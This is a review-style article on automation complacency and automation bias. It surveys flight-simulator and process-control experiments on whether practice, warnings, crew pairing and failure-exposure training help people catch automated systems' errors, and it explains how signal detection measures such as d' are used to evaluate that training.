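# Training People to Catch the Mistakes of Automated Systems

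## Why people stop checking reliable machines, and how training is measured

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes call for. It occurs wherever people have to catch the mistakes of a machine that is nearly always right, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot, a pharmacist uses prescribing software, or a programmer reviews code written by an AI agent. People do this job badly, which psychologists have known since radar operators in the Second World War began to miss the echoes they were supposed to find. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users become less able to spot those that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points this out for software that advises doctors on prescriptions.

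An obvious remedy is to train the reviewers. The success of a course or exercise depends on whether they catch more of the machine's errors afterwards, whether they also reject more of its correct output, and how long any change lasts.

### What the words mean

A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check a machine's output. Suppose a pharmacist reviews the doses that a program proposes. In her first month, she opens the patient's record for every dose. A year later, she opens it for one dose in thirty, although the program makes mistakes just as often. This drop in checking is called complacency if the skipped checks were worth making.

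A check is worth making when p × q × H is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, H the harm done by an undetected error, and c the cost of checking. Suppose one dose in 50 is wrong, a check finds seven errors in ten, and an undetected error costs £500. The average check saves £7, so skipping it to save £2 of working time is complacent. If only one dose in 10,000 is wrong, the same check saves less than four pence on average, and skipping it is sensible. A fall in checking is therefore not enough to show complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, reports that definitions of complacency generally also require the poor monitoring to lead to a failure. But a pharmacist who skips worthwhile checks for a year has been complacent even if nothing goes wrong.

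Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence oneself. A doctor shows it when she prescribes for the computer's diagnosis without opening the blood results on the same screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes discounting information that contradicts the machine in its definition, and cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Over-reliance is a broader term for accepting a machine's output when one would have done better alone.

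People who stop checking a machine make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a prescribing program gives no warning about two drugs that clash and the pharmacist dispenses both. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when a satnav directs a driver down a closed road and he drives past the closure sign.

### Long watches

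The oldest explanation for missed signals is the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth, who published the first major laboratory studies in 1948, had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Detection had reliably dropped after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed and highlights Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive, a simple form of training, had no effect.

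Researchers still disagree about why people become less vigilant over time. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) sorts the theories into two camps. On one view, sustained watching is hard and uses up some mental resource. On the other, it is so dull that the mind wanders. Klein and Feltmate do not expect any single theory to explain the decline, since each fits some of the data and several causes can operate at once.

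Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, although both lead to missed signals. The decrement sets in during a single watch, and a break reverses much of it. Complacency grows out of a person's history with a particular machine, so there is little reason to think a break would cure it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) gives the example of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators come to underestimate the possibility of failure. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about one chance in 500 of meeting such a fault, so checking for it can easily seem pointless.

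### Several tasks at once

Reviewers usually have other work to do, and it tends to be more pressing than checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how this affects the checking. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while they also watched four gauges and a map and pressed a button when an event needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

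The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. On another six events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, but their remaining errors were concentrated on the events where the aid failed.

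The students guessed that the aid flagged about 81% of events, when it actually flagged 94%. They neglected the gauges even though they underestimated the aid, so they would have learned nothing new from a lecture on how machines can fail.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency of this kind appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they did in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People notice at once when they neglect the joystick, because the symbol drifts off its target, but neglecting a gauge has no consequence until the aid misses something. Skitka's experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. She did not vary the number of tasks, and the students with the aid tracked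 the target no better than the others, so it is unclear where the attention they withdrew from the gauges went.

The effects of reliability, workload and fatigue probably add up. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. These conditions often occur together in hospitals in the evening.

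### Skipped checks that nothing punishes

Workload explains why a reviewer skips a check on a busy day, but not why she skips one on a quiet day. One explanation is what psychologists call learned carelessness. Suppose a machine gets one output in fifty wrong. Each time the reviewer checks an output and finds it correct, she sees no benefit from having checked. After enough of these, she trusts the machine more and leaves out part of the check. The output is usually correct anyway, so nothing bad happens and she saves a minute. This encourages her to take the shortcut again, and then to skip more of the check. In many jobs she doesn't learn even from the outputs that are wrong, because the errors come to light weeks later in another department.

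In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) contrast this loop with a second one that works in the opposite direction. When people encounter a machine failure, they trust the machine less and go back to checking it. Failure exposure training is based on this idea. Learners experience actual failures and are not just warned about them.

The evidence for the loop is weaker than its plausibility suggests. Reichenbach and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. The students' trust in the aid rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but those who had seen twenty correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept a wrong one than those who had seen five. Their checking also did not decline significantly over two hours. However, the experimenters had just warned them to verify every diagnosis, and two hours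 is short compared with a working year. The result does not refute learned carelessness, but longer studies are still needed to show that rising trust leads people to stop checking.

### Looking without taking in

Some reviewers keep checking the evidence but stop processing it, although everything above assumes that a reviewer who looks will see what is there. In the same experiment, a few students opened every reading they needed to expose the wrong diagnosis and still accepted it. When the experimenters later asked what the readings had been, most of these students could not recall them correctly. Several reported a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown it well below normal.

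Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and distinguish it from two other routes to a commission error. A person may not look at all, or may look, notice the contradiction and still follow the machine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, regard only the last case as a decision bias in the strict sense. It seems to be uncommon, since most people who followed wrong advice in the earlier experiments they discuss had not verified it properly.

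The difference between not looking and looking without taking anything in matters when designing a course. A trainer can get people to look by drilling a checklist, and a supervisor can confirm from the computer's log that a reviewer opened the right screens, but neither would notice a reviewer who opened them and absorbed nothing. Generative AI may make this worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that people put less effort into forming an alternative interpretation when a language model gives them a fluent, coherent recommendation, and without an alternative in mind, it is harder to notice that a reading does not fit.

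### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, studying complacency in people who monitor a process and automation bias in people who receive advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model explains both as results of where people direct their attention.

The model starts from complacency potential, a person's readiness to be inattentive towards a particular system. This depends on the person's attitudes to technology and on the machine's properties, especially how reliable it is and how constant that reliability is. Workload, competing tasks and other features of the situation determine whether the readiness turns into actual inattention. An inattentive person looks at less of the available information, or looks at it without processing it. If the machine's output is correct, nothing goes wrong, which raises the complacency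 potential. If the machine has missed a problem, the person makes an omission error, and if its advice is wrong, the person makes a commission error. The complacency potential falls again if the person discovers the failure.

On this account, the pilot who does not glance at a gauge and the doctor who does not open the blood results are doing the same thing. The model also accounts for Skitka's students, who knew that the aid was fallible, because knowing that a machine can err does not by itself make anyone look at a gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

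The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any result after the fact, because it lets personal, situational and machine-related factors all interact without quantifying them. It is more useful for identifying what each kind of training is supposed to change. A warning is meant to change people's attitudes, exposure to failures is meant to change the feedback they get from experience, and a checklist is meant to change how they sample information.

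### Catches, false rejections and d'

To measure whether training has worked, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody does. Experimenters and some employers therefore test or train reviewers with planted errors, which are known errors or targets deliberately added to the work. They can then measure the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. They can also measure the false rejection rate, which is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

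The catch rate is the figure most people ask for, and it can mislead badly, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the point for vigilance research, where many studies have reported detections alone. Their remedy is signal detection theory. Imagine that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but with overlap. Plotted along a line, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects whatever lies beyond a certain point on the line, the criterion. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious moves the criterion, and catches and false rejections rise together. A reviewer who gets better at telling wrong from right has pulled the curves apart. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity,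 d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means the reviewer rejects correct and wrong outputs at the same rate.

In a hypothetical case, a machine produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks them before training and again after taking one of two courses.

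| | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 980) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 2.07 |
| After training A | 14 | 12 | 70% | 1.2% | 2.77 |
| After training B | 14 | 150 | 70% | 15.3% | 1.55 |

Before training, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.0102) is −2.32, which gives 2.07. After training A, the sum is 0.52 + 2.25, or 2.77. The two courses would score the same if only catches were counted, since graduates of both catch six more errors than before. But the graduate of training A rejects only two more correct outputs than before, while the graduate of training B rejects 140 more. Of the 164 outputs that the graduate of training B sends back, 150 are correct, and colleagues will soon stop taking the rejections seriously.

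Training B made the reviewer more suspicious but also somewhat worse at telling errors from correct output. With the original d' of 2.07, the reviewer could have reached 14 catches by rejecting more readily, with about 60 false rejections. After Training B, the reviewer made 150. That would still be worthwhile in some jobs, where a missed error kills someone and a false rejection wastes a minute. d' is useful because it separates how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct output from how readily the reviewer objects, but it doesn't determine how many false rejections are acceptable.

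Stricter criteria are easy to confuse with a better ability to tell signals from noise. Klein and Feltmate recount a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that practice had increased correct detections and reduced false ones, and supposed that the observers had adopted stricter criteria. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist who was bringing signal detection theory into the field, disagreed because stricter criteria would have lowered both figures. Practice had made the observers better at telling signals from noise, which is what one hopes training will do.

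This measure can also mislead. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one correct output in 980 can hardly reject fewer. If she then becomes more reluctant to object, she catches fewer mistakes while her false rejections stay the same, and the formula shows a loss of discrimination that didn't happen. Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate describe, showed this with a task in which people watched for words naming four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in lures, which were names of animals without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to decline over time when they analysed all the responses together. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the decline disappeared, and the remaining change was that people had grown more cautious. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never declines. A test of training should therefore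 include correct outputs that look wrong.

The formula fails when there are no false rejections, because z(0) is minus infinity, so analysts usually add half a case to each count. Small samples are also a problem. If one reviewer catches 8 of 20 wrong outputs before training and 14 of 20 after, the improvement is near the limit of what chance alone could plausibly produce. A convincing trial needs many reviewers or many planted errors, plus a comparison group that takes the same tests without the training.

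### Whether the effect lasts and travels

Retention means that a training effect is still measurable days, weeks or months later. A test on the afternoon of the course is a poor measure of retention, because people who have spent the morning hearing about machine errors expect to find some. A better test is given a month later, unannounced, during ordinary work.

The choice of measure also matters. In the life-support experiment, students who were given a wrong diagnosis at the start lost trust in the aid and slowly regained much of it, but they kept checking thoroughly until the end of the session. If the experiment had measured only trust, the lesson would have seemed to be wearing off, even though the students' behaviour had not changed. The session lasted two hours, so the experiment does not show whether they would have checked as thoroughly the following week.

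Transfer means that a training effect carries over to tasks, machines or error types on which the person did not train. Pharmacists who have practised on wrong doses may get good at spotting them and still pass a correct dose made out to the wrong patient. They may also lose the benefit when the hospital buys a different program. Transfer matters because the dangerous failure is often one that nobody anticipated, and trainers can only rehearse the failures they have thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which their oversight matters most.

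### Training or a different screen

Training changes the person, while a change to the interface alters the screen or the order of work and affects anyone who uses it, trained or not. One way to tell the two effects apart is to test the reviewer again on the old screen, where an effect of training should remain.

Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation is an interface change in this sense. Psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It requires no course, and there is no reason to expect its benefit to last after a designer removes the step. Showing an explanation beside the AI's advice is another such change. According to the same paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing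 the task alone.

Training and interface design also limit each other. Pilots are among the most thoroughly trained operators, yet *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots. No course will enable a reviewer to check a reading that the screen does not show. If an experiment introduces a course and a new display together, its sponsors cannot tell from the results which one to pay for.

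Planted errors can both change a reviewer's working conditions and train her. While they are in use, she sees more errors than the machine makes on its own, and often learns at once whether she caught them. Mackworth's feedback similarly worked by changing the conditions of the watch. To show that planted errors have also trained reviewers, an employer would have to stop planting them and see whether reviewers still catch the machine's own mistakes.

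## Practice, warnings and crew training in flight simulators

People may fail to monitor a reliable machine because they are new to it, in which case more practice should help, or because nobody has made it clear that the machine can fail, in which case a warning should be enough. Both remedies are cheap, and psychologists have tested them in simplified flight simulators since the early 1990s, mostly with students and sometimes with professional pilots.

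### Steady and changeable machines

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a desktop-computer flight simulation. Twenty-four of them simultaneously kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and supervised a program that monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge. If the program detected the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it in four seconds. If not, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press the right key.

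For half of these people, the program caught faults at a steady rate, 14 of the 16 in every block for some and nine of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), who first reported the experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, expected the steady program to make people more complacent. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet a device in the same circumstances settle early on a view of it and stop questioning that view.

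The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people with the changeable program caught significantly more of the faults it missed. They caught more than 80% after 40 minutes, while the other group's rate stayed low. The program was equally reliable on average for both groups, and both had detected most faults when they monitored the gauges by hand, so neither the number of misses nor a lack of skill explains the gap. Both groups also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better group did not neglect its other work. The remaining 16 people had only the gauges to supervise, and they detected the missed faults very efficiently with either program.

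For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had worked with the steady program improved but still caught fewer faults than the others, possibly because the simulator gave them little to learn from. It corrected any fault left alone for ten seconds, so a person who looked away for that long might never find out they had missed one.

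The experimenters had warned all 24 people that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. But they had also undercut this warning by telling them to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the program was monitoring the gauges. Every group received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. It does show that people can overlook many of a machine's misses even when they know they are responsible for catching them.

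### Longer practice

Participants in that experiment had practised for only ten minutes. Indramani Singh, who co-wrote it, later tested whether longer training would help, working with colleagues at Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi. In *Effect of Training on Workload in Flight Simulation Task Performance* (Singh, Sharma and Singh, 2005), 30 students practised the same three jobs by hand, half of them for 30 minutes and half for 60. They then worked for an hour with a program that caught 87.5% of the gauge faults. The students with longer training caught 41.67% of the faults that the program missed, and the others caught 37.82%, a difference that was not significant. The two groups had caught 65% and 70% of faults during the manual training, so they knew how to read the gauges.

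Thirty students are too few to settle whether the extra half-hour of practice helped, as the paper acknowledges. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on the difference between the groups, so the practice might have raised the catch rate by as much as 20 points or lowered it by as much as 12.

A larger experiment changed the kind of practice as well as the amount. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested 120 people who had never used the simulator. Participants practised manually for ten minutes, then trained for 30 or 60 minutes with the automation on, so they practised supervising the program as well as reading the gauges. The program caught 25%, 50% or 87.5% of the faults, depending on the group.

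The longer training again showed no benefit. People who trained for an hour caught 48.57% of the program's misses, and those who trained for half an hour caught 49.25%. Scores varied so much from person to person that a benefit of up to about 12 points remains possible, but the averages give no evidence of one. False alarms were rare at all three levels of reliability, but the paper does not compare them between the two lengths of training.

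The program's reliability mattered more than the training. Participants caught 59% of the faults the program missed when it was least reliable, 46% at the middle level and 42% when it was most reliable. Part of this difference may be because the least reliable program missed six times as many faults as the most reliable one, which gave participants more to find. In every condition, some participants caught nothing in at least one ten-minute block.

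Both experiments compared some practice with more practice. Neither included a group that went straight from the ten-minute introduction to the test, and neither tested anyone on a later day. A second half-hour of the same exercise is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile, but the experiments don't show what the first half-hour achieves.

*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews the rest of the series. Telling people how well they had done did not help them detect more of the faults the program missed. An earlier study put the gauges in the centre of the screen, in case people were missing faults because they seldom looked towards the edge, but this did not help either. Professional pilots were about as complacent on the test as people who had never flown.

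One experiment in the review did improve detection. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy had people supervise a program that caught 87.5% of faults. After 40 minutes, a tone and an on-screen message alerted them that they would soon have to monitor the gauges themselves. They did so for ten minutes, and then the program took over again. One group did this regardless of performance, and another only if their catch rate had fallen below 55%. Both groups caught more of the program's misses afterward, although they had done no better than a comparison group beforehand.

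Ten minutes of manual work in the middle of the job thus had an effect that an extra half-hour beforehand did not. It may have reminded people to check the gauges after they had stopped looking. If so, it is closer to a schedule change than to training, and people would need it repeatedly. The experiment followed them for only 40 minutes after the manual work, which is too short to show whether they would.

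### Warned students who followed the aid

The program in these experiments corrected faults by itself. The aid that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave to students only recommended actions. The students made many omission and commission errors with it, even though the experimenters had warned them it was imperfect.

After the flights, Skitka asked the students with the aid for their opinion of it. Those who believed that it made their responses more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more omission and commission errors. Each belief correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at about 0.6 with commission errors. The students answered after making the errors, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Still, the pattern suggests that people can accept that a machine is fallible and yet feel that they are no longer responsible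 for watching the gauges. The same researchers therefore also experimented with holding people accountable for their performance.

### Partners, prompts and a lesson about bias

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a partner, a reminder on the screen or better instructions would reduce these errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and the response buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid.

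Skitka also varied the instructions crews received beforehand. The experimenter told some crews that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. A third group was told to check and also learned about automation bias. The experimenter explained that people tend to rely too heavily on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid each.

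Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors.

| What Skitka changed | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No effect | No effect |
| The word "Verify" on the screen | No effect | No effect |
| Told that they must check, instead of that they could | No effect | 3.31 instead of 3.84, not a significant difference |
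| Told that they must check, and taught about automation bias | No effect | 2.59 instead of 3.84 |

Surprisingly, two-person crews did no better than individuals. If two people each missed three events in ten independently, both would miss the same event only about one time in ten. The partners must therefore have overlooked the same events, or each left the watching to the other. Psychologists have long known that people put less effort into a shared task, an effect called social loafing. The multiplications may also have contributed, since they gave the co-pilot a reason to look away from the instruments.

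The lesson about bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but crews that received it still followed 43% of the aid's wrong recommendations. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, concluded that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

It is less certain that the explanation of bias added anything to the effect of the order to check. Skitka reports a significant difference between crews that heard both and those that heard only the order. But with about 32 crews in each group and the wide variation in scores she reports, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly one experiment in seven. The evidence for a gap between the lesson and the ordinary instructions is much stronger.

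Skitka also gives no figures for how these crews treated the aid's correct recommendations. The crews may have been better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (a higher d'), or they may only have differed in how readily they accepted any recommendation (a shift in the criterion).

The lesson covered omission errors as thoroughly as commission errors but reduced only commission errors. A likely explanation is that a wrong recommendation appears at a definite moment, when the message on the screen can remind the crew of the lesson and they know which gauge to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the crew has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight while also attending to the joystick. Hearing about this once before take-off may not be enough to make it a habit. There was also less room for improvement, because about half of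 the participants made no omission errors.

### Professional pilots

Students in a laboratory have little flying experience and face no real consequences for mistakes, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials.

The trade publication Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the preparation, the experimenters reminded them that an engine fire shows up on five indicators besides the central alerting system. When that system later gave a false fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that a message from the system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs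 it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it, so repeating it in a classroom would probably have changed little. The consequences of a mistake may also have influenced them, even though they judged that shutting down the engine on this evidence was the less safe choice. A pilot who ignores a real fire can lose the aircraft, whereas an airliner can fly on after losing one engine, so it is tempting to shut down the engine before checking for a fire.

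Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots in crews of two, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted there too. That experiment had no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether a second professional reduces the number of errors. The student experiment is a better test of that question, but its co-pilots were doing arithmetic and had never trained as a crew. Airlines teach their pilots to cross-check each other, and the student results may not show how much such training can help.

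The equipment seems to make a large difference even among trained crews. In another study that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

### The verdict of 2010

In their 2010 review of this literature, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

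The first conclusion fits the evidence fairly well. Doubling the training time had no measurable effect in Varanasi, and pilots with years of experience were about as complacent as novices. But researchers had tested only half an hour to an hour of practice. The pilots' experience had also taught them to fly with the automation but given them very little practice in catching its failures, because it had worked on nearly all of their flights. If anything, such experience could be expected to make people check less.

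The review's second conclusion is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since no training in these experiments eliminated automation bias. But a reader could easily take it to mean that training has no effect, which the crew experiment contradicts. In that experiment, published ten years before the review, a lesson before the flight stopped about one in five wrong recommendations from getting through. The conclusion holds better for omission errors, which no form of instruction reduced, though the evidence comes largely from one experiment in which students heard a single explanation and then flew four short flights.

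Warnings have been tested even less rigorously. The 1993 participants, Skitka's students and the pilots with the false fire alarm were all warned and still made many errors. But none of these experiments included an unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. The crew experiment did vary the instructions, and its results suggest that their content matters.

The evidence also doesn't support a conclusion about every kind of training. In most of these studies, people either repeated the normal task or were only told that the machine might fail. Some of the Varanasi participants practised with a program that missed faults, but they received feedback only after the training ended. Other experimenters have deliberately let trainees experience a machine's failures. Those trainees then checked its advice more thoroughly but did not reliably make fewer commission errors.

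## Rehearsing machine failures in a process-control simulator

A trainer can warn people that a machine sometimes fails, or let them see it fail before they come to depend on it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have compared the two methods in a series of experiments on failure exposure. Dietrich Manzey, who took part in all of them, also co-wrote the 2010 review that concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. His group's results are more encouraging, although the benefit was narrow.

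### A spacecraft cabin with hidden readings

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The group adapted it from software that other researchers had developed for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a closed cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*. The simulated system automatically regulates the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Occasionally a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and a diagnostic aid names the fault and usually lists the steps to deal with it. The operator sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was correct.

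Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears. Checking the aid therefore competes with other work, as it did in the flight simulators.

AutoCAMS differs from those simulators in how it measures checking. The tank levels, gas flows and graphs that a participant needs to verify a diagnosis stay hidden until she clicks on them, and they disappear after ten seconds. The computer logs every click. The experimenters work out beforehand which readings, usually two to four, would confirm or refute each diagnosis. If a diagnosis requires four readings and a participant opens three before ordering the repair, she scores 0.75.

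This score covers only the diagnoses the aid gives. To find out whether people also look for faults the aid has missed, the experimenters count clicks in the two minutes before each fault, when no alarm is on and everything seems normal.

With these two measures, researchers can observe complacency even while the aid is working perfectly, instead of inferring it from errors. However, a click shows only that someone opened a reading.

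### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

The group's first experiment had 24 participants. The experimenters told all of them that the aid might fail, and half also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to establish whether seeing wrong diagnoses in training had helped prevent this mistake.

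The click logs also showed that participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked more once the aid had named a fault, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore ran a second experiment in which trainees experienced missed alarms instead.

The experimenters recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten. The experimenters asked these students to write down every fault they noticed and gave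 them feedback after each 20-minute block, so that anyone who overlooked a missed alarm would learn of it.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, making 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the others. At the first missed alarm, 18.2% of them (about two in 11) failed to notice the fault before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% (about eight in ten) of the students who had only heard the warning. Because the groups were so small, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 80 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

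At the second missed alarm, the gap had almost gone. The students with failure training again missed the fault in 18.2% of cases, and the warned students now missed it in only 22.2%, probably because the first missed alarm had taught them what the training had taught the other group. The benefit of the training was therefore limited to the first missed alarm. That alarm may matter most, because in a real spacecraft or chemical plant it could lead to an accident.

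At the end, 74% of the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, split almost evenly between the two groups, even though the aid had just missed two faults for every student.

By that point both groups had experienced missed alarms, so comparing them no longer isolated the effect of the failure training. The first nine faults give better evidence because the aid had not yet failed during the test. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the aid's diagnoses, so the failure training did not appear to have made students check them more carefully. However, with only about a dozen students in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

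The two experiments suggest that rehearsing a type of failure protects people against that type. Practice with wrong diagnoses led people to check diagnoses, and practice with missed alarms led them to watch the system when no alarm was on. Neither habit carried over to the other type of failure. Students who made one type of error were also no more likely to make the other. A hospital that trains pharmacists on wrong doses from its prescribing program may thus do little to help them notice when the program fails to give a warning.

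Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly good news, because people should trust each function of a machine according to its own record, and the students seem to have done so. But it makes training more work, and they recommend that courses include failures of every automated function. The finding conflicts with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others. Researchers who study simpler warning systems also disagree about whether missed alarms and false alarms affect separate habits.

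### A single failure at the start

Reichenbach and colleagues returned to wrong diagnoses and tested whether seeing one would be enough. They divided their 88 students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Anyone who followed this diagnosis soon found out it was wrong, because a wrong repair order leaves the alarm on. The other two groups started with correct diagnoses. Every group received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either five correct ones (half an hour of work) or twenty (two hours).

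| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, after an early failure | Followed it, with no early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

Overall, the early failure reduced commission errors by more than three-quarters, but nearly all of the difference came from students who took the test after half an hour. Among those who had worked for two hours, three students who had not experienced an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had. The protection could wear off, or this pattern could be chance, since two or three students behaving differently would change either row of the table. The evidence for a benefit is much stronger after half an hour than after two hours.

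The effect on checking was more lasting. Over the two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly. The extra checking did not take measurably more time.

The early failure also lowered the students' trust in the aid, which recovered slowly even though they did not check its diagnoses any less. Their trust ratings were still low after five more correct diagnoses, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 to make up for the wrong one. The ratings never reached those of students who had seen only correct diagnoses. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less.

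### Opening every reading and still agreeing

Some students followed a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the readings that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues found the highest rate of this in an experiment without failure exposure. Of their 56 engineering students, 14 diagnosed faults by hand and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. The simplest version only named the fault, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the steps itself once the student agreed.

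After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the mistake. Acceptance did not differ reliably among the three versions. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the evidence was not hard to interpret. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

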